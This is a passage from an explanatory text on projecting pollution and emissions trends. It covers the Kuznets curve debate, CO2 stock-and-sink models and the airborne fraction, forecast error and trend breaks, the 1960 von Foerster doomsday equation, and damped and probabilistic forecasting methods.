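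Most later studies fit this equation, with separate constants for each country and year:

ln(emissions per person) = constant + b ln y + c(ln y)²

Here y is income per person. If b is positive and c is negative, emissions peak at an income of e^(−b/2c).

Stern's main criticism is statistical. Income and emissions both drift over decades, and two drifting series can look closely related in a regression even if neither affects the other. Researchers can guard against this by testing for cointegration, which means checking whether the series keep a stable long-run relationship. Few early studies did so. Perman and Stern (1999), in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve*, began to do so with sulphur data from 74 countries over 30 years. Stern concluded in a 2003 review that the curve disappears when researchers use appropriate methods.

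The turning point also depends heavily on which countries are in the data. Two studies that relied mostly on rich countries found that sulphur emissions peaked at incomes of about $8,000 and $10,000 per person. A study with a wider range of incomes put the peak above $100,000, which in practice means there was no peak.

Even if the curve were real, applying it to average world income would make projected emissions too low. Suppose three equally populous countries have incomes of $2,000, $2,000 and $14,000 per person. Their average income of $6,000 is above a turning point of $5,000, but in two of the three, emissions still rise with income. Trade causes a similar problem. If rich countries became cleaner partly by importing goods from dirtier factories abroad, the last countries to become rich will have no poorer countries to import from.

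Stern attributes the apparent curve to differences in growth rates. He argues that emissions rise with income at every income level, by less than 1% for each 1% rise in income, while better technology and regulation reduce them over time in rich and poor countries alike. Suppose each 1% of growth adds 0.8% to emissions, and technology and regulation cut them by 2% a year. Emissions then rise by 2.8% a year in an economy growing by 6%, and fall by 0.4% a year in one growing by 2%. Middle-income countries often grow faster than rich ones, so a chart of many countries shows pollution rising and then falling with income, even though higher income never reduces it.

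These explanations lead to different projections, because faster growth in a poor country brings the peak in emissions closer if the Kuznets curve is right, but delays it if Stern is right. Anjum, Burke and colleagues (2014) tested several explanations together and found no significant Kuznets effect for either sulphur or carbon in their full sample. Sulphur emissions showed a strong decline over time, as Stern's account predicts.

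Sulphur dioxide still fits the curve better than CO2. It damages lungs and causes acid rain, mostly in the region that releases it, so the people who pay for controls also get much of the benefit. Power stations can remove it from their exhaust and keep burning coal. A country that cuts its CO2 emissions pays the cost itself but shares the benefit with the whole world, and capturing CO2 from chimneys is still rare.

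Income alone doesn't explain the recent fall in many rich countries' CO2 emissions well, even though the fall could look like a late turning point. Countries on every continent have achieved absolute decoupling. In 2025, according to the IEA, emissions even grew faster in advanced economies than in emerging ones for the first time since the 1990s. This was partly because of cold weather and expensive gas in the United States, so that one year is weak evidence.

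### Clean energy and rising demand

A study led by Le Quéré, published in *Nature Climate Change* in November 2026, measures in tonnes how close the world is to the threshold. According to Carbon Brief, it finds that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add.

*《自然·气候变化》刊发研究显示：2026年全球二氧化碳排放量将暂时下降* (央广网, the website of China National Radio, 2026) reports that economic growth and changes in energy use would add 2.59 billion tonnes to yearly emissions between 2025 and 2028. On current trends, the three technologies would offset 1.64 billion tonnes of this increase, or 64%. With faster deployment, they would offset about 2 billion tonnes, or nearly 80%.

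The remaining 0.95 billion tonnes would raise fossil CO2 emissions by about 0.8% a year, the same as their average growth rate for 2019–2025. Faster deployment would reduce this to about 0.5% a year. To keep emissions flat, the three technologies would have to offset nearly 60% more than they do on current trends. The small fall in 2026 doesn't contradict this, because much of it is due to the oil shock.

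The two-thirds figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the technologies, and such estimates vary with what they include. The study estimates that solar and wind avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives 10.3 billion tonnes for clean electricity, a broader category.

Researchers also describe the same facts differently. *Energy demand and decarbonization in 2025 and beyond* (2026) says that renewables have mostly covered new demand rather than displacing fossil fuels. In *The world without solar and wind?*, Hausfather (2026) responds to the stronger claim that clean energy merely adds to total energy use, arguing that the world would have built more fossil-fuel plants without it. Both accounts can be right, because coal-fired generation can reach a record, as it did in 2024,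 and still be lower than it would have been without wind and solar. The two-thirds figure would be too high if cheap clean power created some of the new demand.

Whether the remaining third disappears depends on how fast yearly installations grow. If the world adds the same amount of clean technology every year, avoided emissions rise linearly, by about 0.55 billion tonnes a year on the study's current trend. Growing demand adds about 0.86 billion tonnes a year to emissions, so if both amounts stay constant, emissions will keep rising. If the yearly gain in avoided emissions instead grew by 10% a year while demand growth stayed the same, it would match the amount added by demand in about five years. Le Quéré says in the Global Carbon Project's announcement that further acceleration could reverse the trend within a few years. But half of the avoided emissions are in China, where SolarPower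 Europe expects fewer solar installations in 2026.

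## Turning yearly emissions into accumulated pollution

If clean energy catches up with rising demand, yearly CO2 emissions will stop growing, but CO2 will keep building up in the atmosphere. The harm from a lasting pollutant depends mostly on how much has accumulated, so the analyst needs a rule for how fast the pollutant disappears as well as a projection of emissions.

### A stock that loses a fixed share every year

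In the simplest rule, the stock S gains the year's emissions E and loses a fixed share k of itself:

change in S per year = E − kS

The average tonne stays in the stock for 1/k years, which is the pollutant's lifetime. *The exponential eigenmodes of the carbon-climate system* (Raupach, 2013) uses lifetimes of about 8 years for methane, 100 years for the refrigerant CFC-12 and 114 years for nitrous oxide.

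After u years, e^(−ku) of each tonne remains, and the stock is the sum of what remains from every past year. If the stock starts at zero, the sum works out as follows for three paths of emissions:

- Constant emissions, E₀: S = (E₀/k)(1 − e^(−kt))
- Linear growth, E₀ + at: S = (E₀ + at)/k − a/k² − (E₀/k − a/k²)e^(−kt)
- Exponential growth, E₀e^(rt): S = (E₀/(r + k))(e^(rt) − e^(−kt))

In the table, emissions start at 10 units a year and either stay constant or initially grow by 2% a year. One pollutant has a lifetime of 10 years (k = 0.1) and the other 100 years (k = 0.01).

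| Emissions | Emissions in year 100 | 10-year lifetime: stock in year 50 | Stock in year 100 | 100-year lifetime: stock in year 50 | Stock in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 99 | 100 | 393 | 632 |
| Linear | 30 | 179 | 280 | 607 | 1,368 |
| Exponential | 74 | 226 | 616 | 704 | 2,340 |

With constant emissions, the stock approaches a ceiling of E₀/k, where yearly losses equal yearly emissions. The short-lived pollutant is within 1% of its ceiling after fifty years. The long-lived pollutant has a ceiling of 1,000 units and is still well below it after a century. Its stock grows by 60% between year 50 and year 100, even though emissions stay constant.

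When emissions grow linearly, the stock eventually lags one lifetime behind them, so it equals the ceiling for the emissions of 1/k years earlier. A lag of 10 years matters little in a projection to 2100, but with a lag of 100 years, most of the response comes after the projection ends.

Suppose the exponential growth stops in year 100 and emissions stay at 74 units a year. The short-lived stock rises by another 20%, mostly within two decades. The long-lived stock more than triples, from 2,340 to about 7,390 units, and the first half of that increase takes 69 years. Stopping the rise immediately would require cutting emissions to the level of the yearly losses, by 17% for the short-lived pollutant and 68% for the long-lived one.

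### The share that stays in the stock

When emissions have grown exponentially for long enough, the e^(−kt) term becomes negligible and the stock is E/(r + k), where E is the current year's emissions. Yearly losses are k times the stock, so they offset a share k/(r + k) of the year's emissions. The rest adds to the stock:

share that stays = r/(r + k)

This share is constant, because neither the level of emissions nor the date appears in the formula. It does depend on k and on r, the growth rate of emissions. Losses are proportional to a stock that built up when emissions were lower. The faster emissions grow, the smaller that stock is compared with the current year's emissions, so losses offset less of those emissions.

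For the pollutant with a 100-year lifetime, the share is 67% if emissions grow by 2% a year and 50% if they grow by 1%. If growth slows from 2% to 1%, an observer might conclude that nature has become better at removing the pollutant, even though k hasn't changed. In Raupach's solution, the gap between the actual share and its final value then shrinks at a rate of r + k, which is 2% a year after the slowdown, so half the gap closes in about 35 years.

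### The airborne fraction of CO2

The airborne fraction is the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the atmosphere. Oceans, plants and soils, which climate scientists call sinks, take up the rest.

Raupach found that total CO2 emissions grew by an average of 1.89% a year from 1850 to 2011, and that the airborne fraction averaged 0.44 from 1959 to 2011. Setting r/(r + k) equal to 0.44, with r at 1.89%, gives a k of 2.4% a year. The airborne fraction stayed roughly constant for half a century while emissions multiplied. Raupach explains that this happens in any system whose losses are proportional to its stock, provided emissions grow exponentially.

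Since 2015, total emissions have grown by only 0.3% a year. If k, the share of excess CO2 that sinks remove each year, had stayed at 2.4%, the airborne fraction would have fallen from 44% to about 36% over ten years, averaging 40%, and would still be heading towards 11%.

The actual fraction is higher. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* puts it at 50% for 2015–2024. *Leveraging Multi-Model Land-Use Emissions Reveals a Rising Airborne Fraction of Atmospheric CO2* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) estimates that its long-term trend had reached about 48% in 2024. From 2015 to 2024, the sinks took up about 5.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or 2.0% of the excess above the pre-industrial level, which is lower than the 2.4% that fits the earlier period.

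A single year is weak evidence of the trend. About 68% of emissions stayed in the atmosphere in 2024, when El Niño weakened the land sink, but *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) puts the share for 2025 at 38%.

### Evidence that the sinks are weakening

Sinks can take up more CO2 every year and still be weakening relative to the amount in the air. Raupach calculated the yearly uptake per unit of excess CO2 and found that it fell by about a third between 1959 and 2011. The excess roughly tripled over the same period, so total yearly uptake about doubled.

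More recently, even the tonnage has stopped growing. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* describes the land sink as relatively stagnant since 2000 and the ocean sink as stagnant since 2016. If k were fixed, both would have grown in proportion to the excess, which has risen by about 60% since 2000. The budget attributes the stagnation largely to climate variability and says climate change has also held back the land sink.

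Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether the airborne fraction is rising. Several early studies found a small rise. Critics attributed it to emissions departing from exponential growth, to volcanic eruptions and El Niño, or to errors in the emissions data. Vera-Valdés finds a larger rise, from 0.32–0.40 in 1959 to 0.47–0.50 in 2024, and offers two reasons why other studies missed it.

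Researchers usually adjust CO2 growth for volcanoes and El Niño before they look for a trend in the airborne fraction, the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the atmosphere. The volcanic adjustment depends almost entirely on the years 1991 to 1993, because Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. When Vera-Valdés replaced the volcanic readings for those years with average values, the estimated effect of volcanoes shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The trend in the airborne fraction also became steeper.

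The other is deforestation and other land-use change, whose emissions are known much less precisely than those from fossil fuels. Most studies use a single series of land-use estimates. Vera-Valdés used 69 and gave less weight to years in which they disagreed. This makes the trend easier to detect, but the result depends heavily on the poorly measured early decades. The weighted estimates put the airborne fraction at about 0.33 in 1959, while the unweighted ones put it nearer 0.40. The rise is also smaller if the data end in 2023, before the exceptional year of 2024, and it is mostly not significant with four of the seven El Niño indices tested.

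Still, a rise in the airborne fraction is more telling because emissions growth has slowed, which should have lowered it. A study in *Nature* estimates that climate change made the sinks about 15% weaker over the past decade than they would otherwise have been, according to Hausfather and Friedlingstein. UC Davis' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025) attributes 8% of the rise in atmospheric CO2 since 1960, or about 9 ppm, to this weakening. These estimates depend on models because nobody can observe a world without climate change.

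Carbon Brief reports that the land sink in 2025 was the largest on record, but this was a rebound from El Niño and doesn't contradict a long-term weakening. The current El Niño will probably reduce the land sink again in 2027.

### Where the simple model fails for CO2

A model with one stock and one loss rate works fairly well for methane, because chemical reactions in the air destroy it. It works less well for CO2, because oceans and plants mostly move carbon elsewhere, and some of it returns to the air. If all emissions stopped, half of the excess CO2 in a one-stock model with a loss rate (k) of 2.4% a year would be gone in 29 years, and nearly all of it within 150.

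More detailed models show much less recovery. *Calibration and Extrapolation of a Simple Global Carbon Balance Model* (Ding and Singer, 2022) uses a thought experiment from a comparison of climate models, in which CO2 rises by 1% a year until it reaches 516 ppm and then all emissions stop. The fitted curve falls quickly at first but levels off at about 413 ppm, with more than half of the excess CO2 still in the air.

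Carbon also moves through different parts of the system at different speeds. In Raupach's larger model, the average carbon atom spends 2.5 years in the fast part of the land store and 250 years in the slow part. The overall uptake rate is a weighted average of many rates, and the weights change when emissions stop growing exponentially. The overall rate can therefore fall even if no individual process has weakened. As a result, the gap between the expected 40% and the observed 50% may make the damage to the sinks look greater than it is.

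The individual processes also change. Warmer soils release more carbon, and seawater takes up a smaller share of additional CO2 as it becomes more acidic. In one high-emission run of Raupach's model, CO2 reaches about 680 ppm in 2100, but only 550 ppm if warming has no effect on the sinks. Across the paper's scenarios, uptake per unit of excess CO2 falls by 2100 to about a third of its level in 2000.

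This makes the model's ceilings unreliable for CO2. If total emissions stayed at the 2026 level of 43.3 billion tonnes a year, the concentration in the one-stock model would eventually level off at about 510 ppm with a k of 2.4%, or 560 ppm with a k of 2.0%. The real concentration could rise above both levels, because k would keep falling.

Warming is roughly proportional to all the CO2 people have ever emitted, as if none of it ever left the atmosphere. Raupach gives about 2°C per trillion tonnes of carbon. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* uses nearly the same ratio, 0.1°C for every 180 billion tonnes of CO2. Constant emissions at the 2026 level would therefore warm the world by another 0.1°C about every four years. If emissions rose linearly, warming would accelerate, and if they rose exponentially, warming would eventually grow exponentially too.

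The rule holds partly because several errors cancel out. Each additional ppm of CO2 traps less heat than the one before, but weaker sinks leave more CO2 in the air, and other greenhouse gases add to the warming. Raupach found that the ratio stayed roughly constant in typical scenarios, even where the airborne fraction changed greatly. The model leaves out possible abrupt changes, such as large releases of carbon from thawing permafrost.

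### Delay after emissions peak

The stock of a pollutant peaks when emissions fall to the level of losses, which can be long after emissions peak. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) illustrates this with the insecticide DDT. After spraying, some DDT evaporates, travels through the air and falls into the ocean, where plankton take it up and fish eat the plankton.

A computer simulation follows the actual world use of DDT from 1940 to 1970. It then assumes that use declines gradually from 1970 and reaches zero in 2000. In the simulation, the amount of DDT in fish keeps rising for more than ten years after use begins to fall, and doesn't return to its 1970 level until 1995.

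A single stock can produce almost the same delay. Suppose DDT has a lifetime of 20 years in the environment, and its use rises linearly from zero in 1940 to a peak in 1970, then falls linearly to zero in 2000. The stock peaks between 11 and 12 years after use does, and takes until about 26 years after 1970 to return to its 1970 level.

Meadows and colleagues conclude that if a pollutant takes a long time to cause harm, controls will take equally long to reduce that harm, but the delay also depends on how fast people cut emissions. If people had stopped using DDT altogether in 1970, the single stock would have started to shrink at once. In the full chain, fish would still have absorbed DDT that was already in the air, the water and the plankton, so their level could have kept rising for a while. Part of the delay in the simulation therefore comes from the environment and part from the 30-year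 phase-out. The warning still holds for any long-lived pollutant, because if governments wait for visible harm before they act, the harm will usually grow for a while before it declines.

### Confusing the stock with the flow

Many people expect a stock to follow the same curve as the flow into it. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) tested this with MIT graduate students. The students read a short description of the carbon cycle and saw a graph in which atmospheric CO2 rose gradually and then levelled off. They had to sketch the emissions that would produce that curve.

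Emissions at the time were about twice as large as removals, so for CO2 to level off, emissions had to fall until they equalled removals. Most students instead thought that CO2 could level off while emissions stayed above removals. A typical sketch showed emissions rising and then levelling off, like the concentration. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compare this to believing that a bathtub will never overflow even though water runs in faster than it drains out.

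Poor knowledge of climate science can't fully explain the mistake. In an earlier experiment, *Bathtub Dynamics* (2000), Booth Sweeney and Sterman showed students graphs of water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the water level. Many got it wrong, although the task needed no climate science and little arithmetic. These pen-and-paper exercises don't directly measure how people judge climate policy. But someone who makes the same mistake about CO2 would expect its concentration to stop rising as soon as emissions stop rising. At today's airborne fraction, emissions would have to fall immediately by about half to stop the rise in concentration.

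## Setting the horizon: how far a trend can be carried

The last decision in a projection is how many years ahead to carry it. Three kinds of error grow with that distance. The analyst may have the right curve with slightly wrong numbers in it, such as a growth rate of 4.5% when the true rate is 4.6%. The analyst may have picked the wrong curve, for example an exponential for something that grows linearly. Or the curve may describe the whole record correctly, but then people start to behave differently and the process behind the data changes. The standard textbook formula for projection error covers only the first kind, which is often the smallest of the three in a long projection.

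### Errors in the fitted numbers

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to n yearly values by least squares and extends it to year x. The standard error of the projection is

SE = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)²/Q)

Here s is the typical size of the residuals, m is the middle of the data period, and Q is the sum of the squared distances of the data years from m. The 1 stands for the scatter of a single year around the line, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Only the last term grows with distance from m, so far from the data it outweighs the others and the error becomes proportional to that distance. If the line is the right curve and nothing changes, the actual value should lie within about two standard errors 95% of the time.

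For an exponential trend, the analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of the data, so the standard error is in logarithms too. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original quantity, so the range runs from the projection divided by e^(2SE) to the projection multiplied by e^(2SE). This factor grows exponentially with the distance projected.

The exponential fitted to fossil CO2 emissions for 1950–1973 can be tested against actual emissions in 2025. The 24 values scatter by about 2.4% around the curve. Their mean year, m, is 1961.5, and the sum of squared deviations from it, Q, is 1,150. The standard error for 2025 is therefore 0.024 × √(1 + 0.04 + 3.51), or 0.051 on the logarithmic scale. The projection is 172 billion tonnes, and dividing and multiplying it by the resulting factor of about 1.11 gives a range of 155 to 190 billion. Actual emissions were 38.4 billion tonnes, nearly 30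 standard errors below the projection.

The formula gives too narrow a range partly because it treats each year's deviation as independent of the last, although emissions were below the fitted curve in every year from 1961 to 1968. A more cautious method is to assume that each year's unusual growth has a permanent effect, so that errors accumulate. The standard error after h years is then σ√(h + h²/n), where σ is the year-to-year variation in growth, about 2.1 percentage points, and n is the number of yearly changes, 23. After 52 years it is 0.27, and the factor is 1.7. Starting from the 1973 level, the projection is 187 billion tonnes, with a range of about 110 to 320 billion. This range is far wider than the first, but its lower end is still nearly three times the actual figure.

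Both calculations take exponential growth for granted, and neither range reaches down to the straight line's 39.7 billion tonnes.

### Breaks in the trend

In *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) and later work, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why forecasts fail. They listed possible causes, including badly estimated numbers, missing variables, faulty data for the starting year and changes after the forecast was made. They concluded that the main cause of serious failure is a sudden shift in the average level or trend of a series.

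They reason that a model with missing variables or imprecise numbers also fits the past imperfectly. As long as the process stays the same, the model's past errors show roughly how large its future errors will be, so the forecaster is not surprised by them. A shift that comes after the data end does not affect the past errors, so even careful fitting would not reveal it.

Many models also keep making the mistake after a shift, because they pull each new forecast back towards the old average or trend. Clements and Hendry's fairly crude remedy is to restart from the latest observation or add the latest error to the next forecast. This makes forecasts noisier in calm periods and helps only once a shift has happened.

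The argument that using a wrong model does limited harm is weaker for long projections of growth, because curves that fit the past almost equally well can end up far apart.

The trend in fossil CO2 emissions has broken roughly three times since 1950, in 1973, around 2000 and around 2010. If breaks occur at random, once every 25 years on average, the chance of h years without one is e^(−h/25). That is 67% for ten years, 37% for 25 years and 5% for 75 years. Three breaks are a very small sample, and another analyst might count two or four. But even with two, the chance of an unbroken trend from now to 2100 would be only about 14%.

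### The population doomsday of 2026

The best-known example of a trend carried too far comes from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual assumption that crowding slows population growth, which leads to a logistic curve. They argued that this may be true of fruit flies but not of people, who communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might be better at overcoming natural hazards, so its growth rate could rise with its size:

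growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

N is the population, and a and k are constants. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times N, so dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k). The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite. With k = 1 this is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, in which 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year until it reaches zero.

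Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted the curve to them by least squares. They got a t₀ of 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), give or take 5.5 years, a K of 179 billion and a k of 0.990. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. *The New York Times* reported at the time that von Foerster had looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th, according to a *Science* news story quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026).

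| Year | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

*World population in billions. The equation's values are for the middle of each year, except in the last row.*

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) cites UN data for the figure of 8.3 billion. The equation did well for about three decades, erring on the low side.

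Writers disagree about when population stopped following the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says the divergence began in the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it was evident from the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), puts the first loss of accuracy around 1993. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* puts the divergence around 2000.

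Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Total world population was ahead of the equation's projection until about 1993. *Papers on World Population*, a reading list by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, includes his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still puts population ahead at the halfway point in 1994.

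The growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier, so someone who compared only the totals would have noticed the break more than a decade late. If k is 1, the time left until the curve reaches infinity is one divided by the growth rate. If growth is hyperbolic, repeating this calculation each year gives the same date. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) cites a calculation of this kind that gave 54 years from 1972, which is 2026 again. In 1990 population was growing by about 1.8% a year, which moved the date to 2046. The present rate of 0.83% gives 2146.

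The choice of plot can hide a trend's failure for even longer. Yakovenko refitted the hyperbola for world population with data up to 2023, which moved the year it reaches infinity to 2030. The refitted curve gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, nearly 40% too many, but the gap looks small on a plot of one divided by population, where large populations lie close together near zero. Yakovenko's replacement curve has population peaking in 2030 at 8.23 billion, which the world has already passed.

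People began having fewer children. The average per woman fell from about five in 1960 to 2.2 now, and yearly births fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people, as the mathematician Sarah Hart explains in *News just in* (2026). Population took 48 years to go from two to four billion and another 48 to reach eight billion, whereas on a hyperbola each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Neither famine nor lack of space forced the fall in births. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

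The slowdown may not be permanent either. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* warns that a subpopulation that keeps a slightly higher growth rate could dominate the total within a few generations.

The margin of 5.5 years covered only errors in the fitted numbers. If t₀ alone moves by that much in either direction, the equation gives between 5.8 and 8.8 billion people for 2000, a range that includes the actual figure. For 2010 it gives at least 8.4 billion, but the world had 7.0 billion. The date was also less certain than the margin suggests. In a later study that Yakovenko describes, changing k from 0.88 to 1.14 was enough to accommodate 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the year of infinity.

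Measured in population doublings, von Foerster and colleagues' extrapolation was longer than their entire record, though they defended it by noting that it went only 4% beyond their last data point. The 4% is right in calendar years, since the extrapolation added 68 years to almost two thousand. But on their curve, population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and it had to double six more times by November 2025, a year before the curve reached infinity.

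### How seriously they meant it

The paper is deliberately funny. It predicts that "our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death" but "will be squeezed to death", and calls for a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady, which would require cutting the birth rate by about half. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) told readers that von Foerster didn't believe population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, agrees in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He says von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed behaviour is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

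Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, defended the paper in print without ever admitting to a joke. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) reports from his archive that he wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, then hurriedly revised it when he learned, just before publication, that the letter was a joke.

The forecast annoyed demographers. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted on Slashdot). Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot answered in *Science* that April with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby lists among the papers in the debate.

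The distinction in that title is a fair defence of part of the 1960 paper. The paper's subtitle is a projection, because it says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. But other passages are forecasts. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. A reader could reasonably take the date as a forecast, whatever von Foerster privately thought. Dorn's own forecast was also wrong, since the equation stayed within about 11% of the actual population for more than thirty years.

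### Electricity demand

Population left its old curve in one direction only. Electricity has had breaks in both.

Americans bought about 690 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1960 and 1,710 billion in 1973, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Sales were growing 7% a year, doubling every ten years, and utilities planned new power stations on the assumption that this would continue. At that rate, sales would have reached 10,600 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000. They reached 3,420 billion, because growth after 1973 averaged only about 2.6% a year. Electricity prices rose in the 1970s after falling for decades, and the economy grew more slowly.

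The utilities were slow to adjust their ten-year demand forecasts, as Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck show in *The NERC Fan* (1985), named after the industry's reliability council. Successive forecasts fell through the late 1970s and early 1980s but stayed above actual demand, forming a fan when plotted together. Clements and Hendry describe this pattern, in which forecasters repeatedly expect the old trend to return. The IEA made the same mistake in the other direction in its solar scenarios.

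Data centres are a smaller and faster-changing case. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American data centres had used 61 billion kilowatt-hours in 2006, about twice as much as in 2000, and projected more than 100 billion by 2011. But their electricity use then hardly grew and was still about 60 billion kilowatt-hours in 2014–2016, according to a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, because more efficient equipment and the move to large cloud facilities offset the growth in computing.

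In 2016 the same laboratory projected almost no growth to 2020. But data centres used 76 billion kilowatt-hours in 2018 and 176 billion in 2023, growth of 18% a year. The laboratory attributes much of the increase to servers with specialized chips for artificial intelligence. Its projection for 2028 is 325 to 580 billion kilowatt-hours. Both the exponential projection from 2007, which was too high, and the flat one from 2016, which was too low, closely followed the data that was recent at the time.

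### Damping the trend

One practical response is to let the trend fade. A damped trend adds a little less each year:

projection after h years = latest level + b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

Here b is the latest yearly increase and φ is a number slightly below 1. If φ is 0.9, the increase shrinks by a tenth every year, and the total rise can never exceed 9b. If φ is 1, the formula gives a straight line.

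The latest level of fossil CO2 emissions is 38.4 billion tonnes, and the average increase since 2010 is 0.34 billion tonnes a year. Continuing that increase in a straight line gives 46.9 billion tonnes in 2050. A damped trend gives 45.0 billion with a φ of 0.98 and 41.2 billion with 0.9.

Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie tested damped trends in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985), using 1,001 series from a forecasting competition organized by the statistician Spyros Makridakis. Damped trends gave better forecasts than straight ones, especially at longer horizons. They did so again in Makridakis's third competition, published in 2000, which had 3,003 series from business, economics and demography.

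These competitions are good evidence that recent trends usually weaken, but their yearly forecasts went no more than six years ahead. Nobody has thousands of fifty-year forecasts to compare. Damping also assumes that growth will slow, so it would have made the projections for solar power and data centres even worse. It is a reasonable default when the analyst knows nothing else about a series.

### Intervals from past errors

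A damped trend still gives only one estimate for each future year. To put a range around that estimate, the analyst can check how far off earlier projections were the same number of years ahead, rather than how well the curve fits past data.

Lynn Kaack and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*. The EIA publishes projections of American energy use, production and prices every year, so there is a long record of its errors. Kaack and colleagues put a bell curve around each new projection, basing its width on the errors of past projections that looked equally far ahead, and checked the resulting ranges against later data. The ranges were generally more accurate than the high and low scenarios the EIA published.

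The growth rates of fossil CO2 emissions allow a rough version of the same calculation. Across the six periods compared earlier, from 1950–1961 to 2010–2025, an analyst who always assumed the latest rate would continue would have been wrong by 0.8, 3.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The typical error (the root mean square) is 1.9 points. The textbook formula gave an uncertainty of 0.07 points for the 1950–1973 growth rate, less than a twentieth of the typical error.

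An error of 1.9 percentage points in the annual growth rate over 25 years multiplies or divides the result by 1.6. Growth of 1.0% a year from 2025 leads to 49 billion tonnes in 2050, so the range is about 31 to 79 billion. The actual value would fall inside it about two thirds of the time if future errors are like past ones. Five errors from periods of unequal length are very weak evidence, and an error in the growth rate might partly average out over 25 years. Still, the range includes both a fall and a doubling, and the record alone can't rule out either.

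Errors in past projections reflect past breaks in the trend, which is their main advantage over the textbook formula, but they can't reflect a kind of break that has never happened. Measuring them also requires comparable projections made long enough ago, and few emissions projections are old enough to show errors at fifty years.

### Probabilistic models

Researchers can simulate the drivers of emissions with a probabilistic model to compensate for the shortage of old projections. They run the model many times with different values for uncertain quantities, such as productivity growth, and count how often each outcome occurs.

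Srikrishnan and colleagues tested their model by giving it data for 1820–1899 and having it project 1900–2019. It missed the rapid growth in emissions after 2000 but captured the later slowdown. After 1950 its ranges were much too wide, because errors had accumulated over many decades. In a second test, they repeatedly withheld forty years of data and refitted the model to the rest. Its 90% ranges contained 93% of the withheld emissions figures. This is a good result, although filling in missing years can be easier than projecting beyond the end of a record.

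The probabilities still depend on assumptions that the data don't determine. Srikrishnan and colleagues therefore ran four versions, with different amounts of fossil fuel in the ground and different beliefs about clean technology. In three of them, carbon-free sources are most likely to reach half of the energy supply around 2100, with a 2.5% prior chance of doing so before 2050. In the fourth, they have a 2.5% chance of doing so before 2100. The assumed amount of fossil fuel changed the projected emissions more than the beliefs about technology did.

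The model also leaves out new climate policy, so its ranges describe baseline emissions and would be too narrow as a forecast of actual emissions. The probabilities can still be useful, because readers can see what they assume and ask for a different version if the assumption about clean energy looks too pessimistic.

### Waste heat and the limits of growth

People sometimes extend an exponential for centuries to prove that it can't continue. The waste-heat argument, which the physicist Tom Murphy popularized in 2011, extends growth in energy use in this way.

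Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. People now use about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the sun, so human waste heat is negligible today. At 100 times the present rate, waste heat would be 4 watts per square metre, which has roughly the same warming effect as doubling atmospheric CO2. At 10,000 times, it would exceed the absorbed sunlight and bring the average surface temperature close to the boiling point of water.

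| Growth in energy use | Years to 100 times today's use | Years to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% a year | 200 | 400 |
| 1% a year | 460 | 930 |
| Linear, adding 1% of today's use every year | 9,900 | 1,000,000 |

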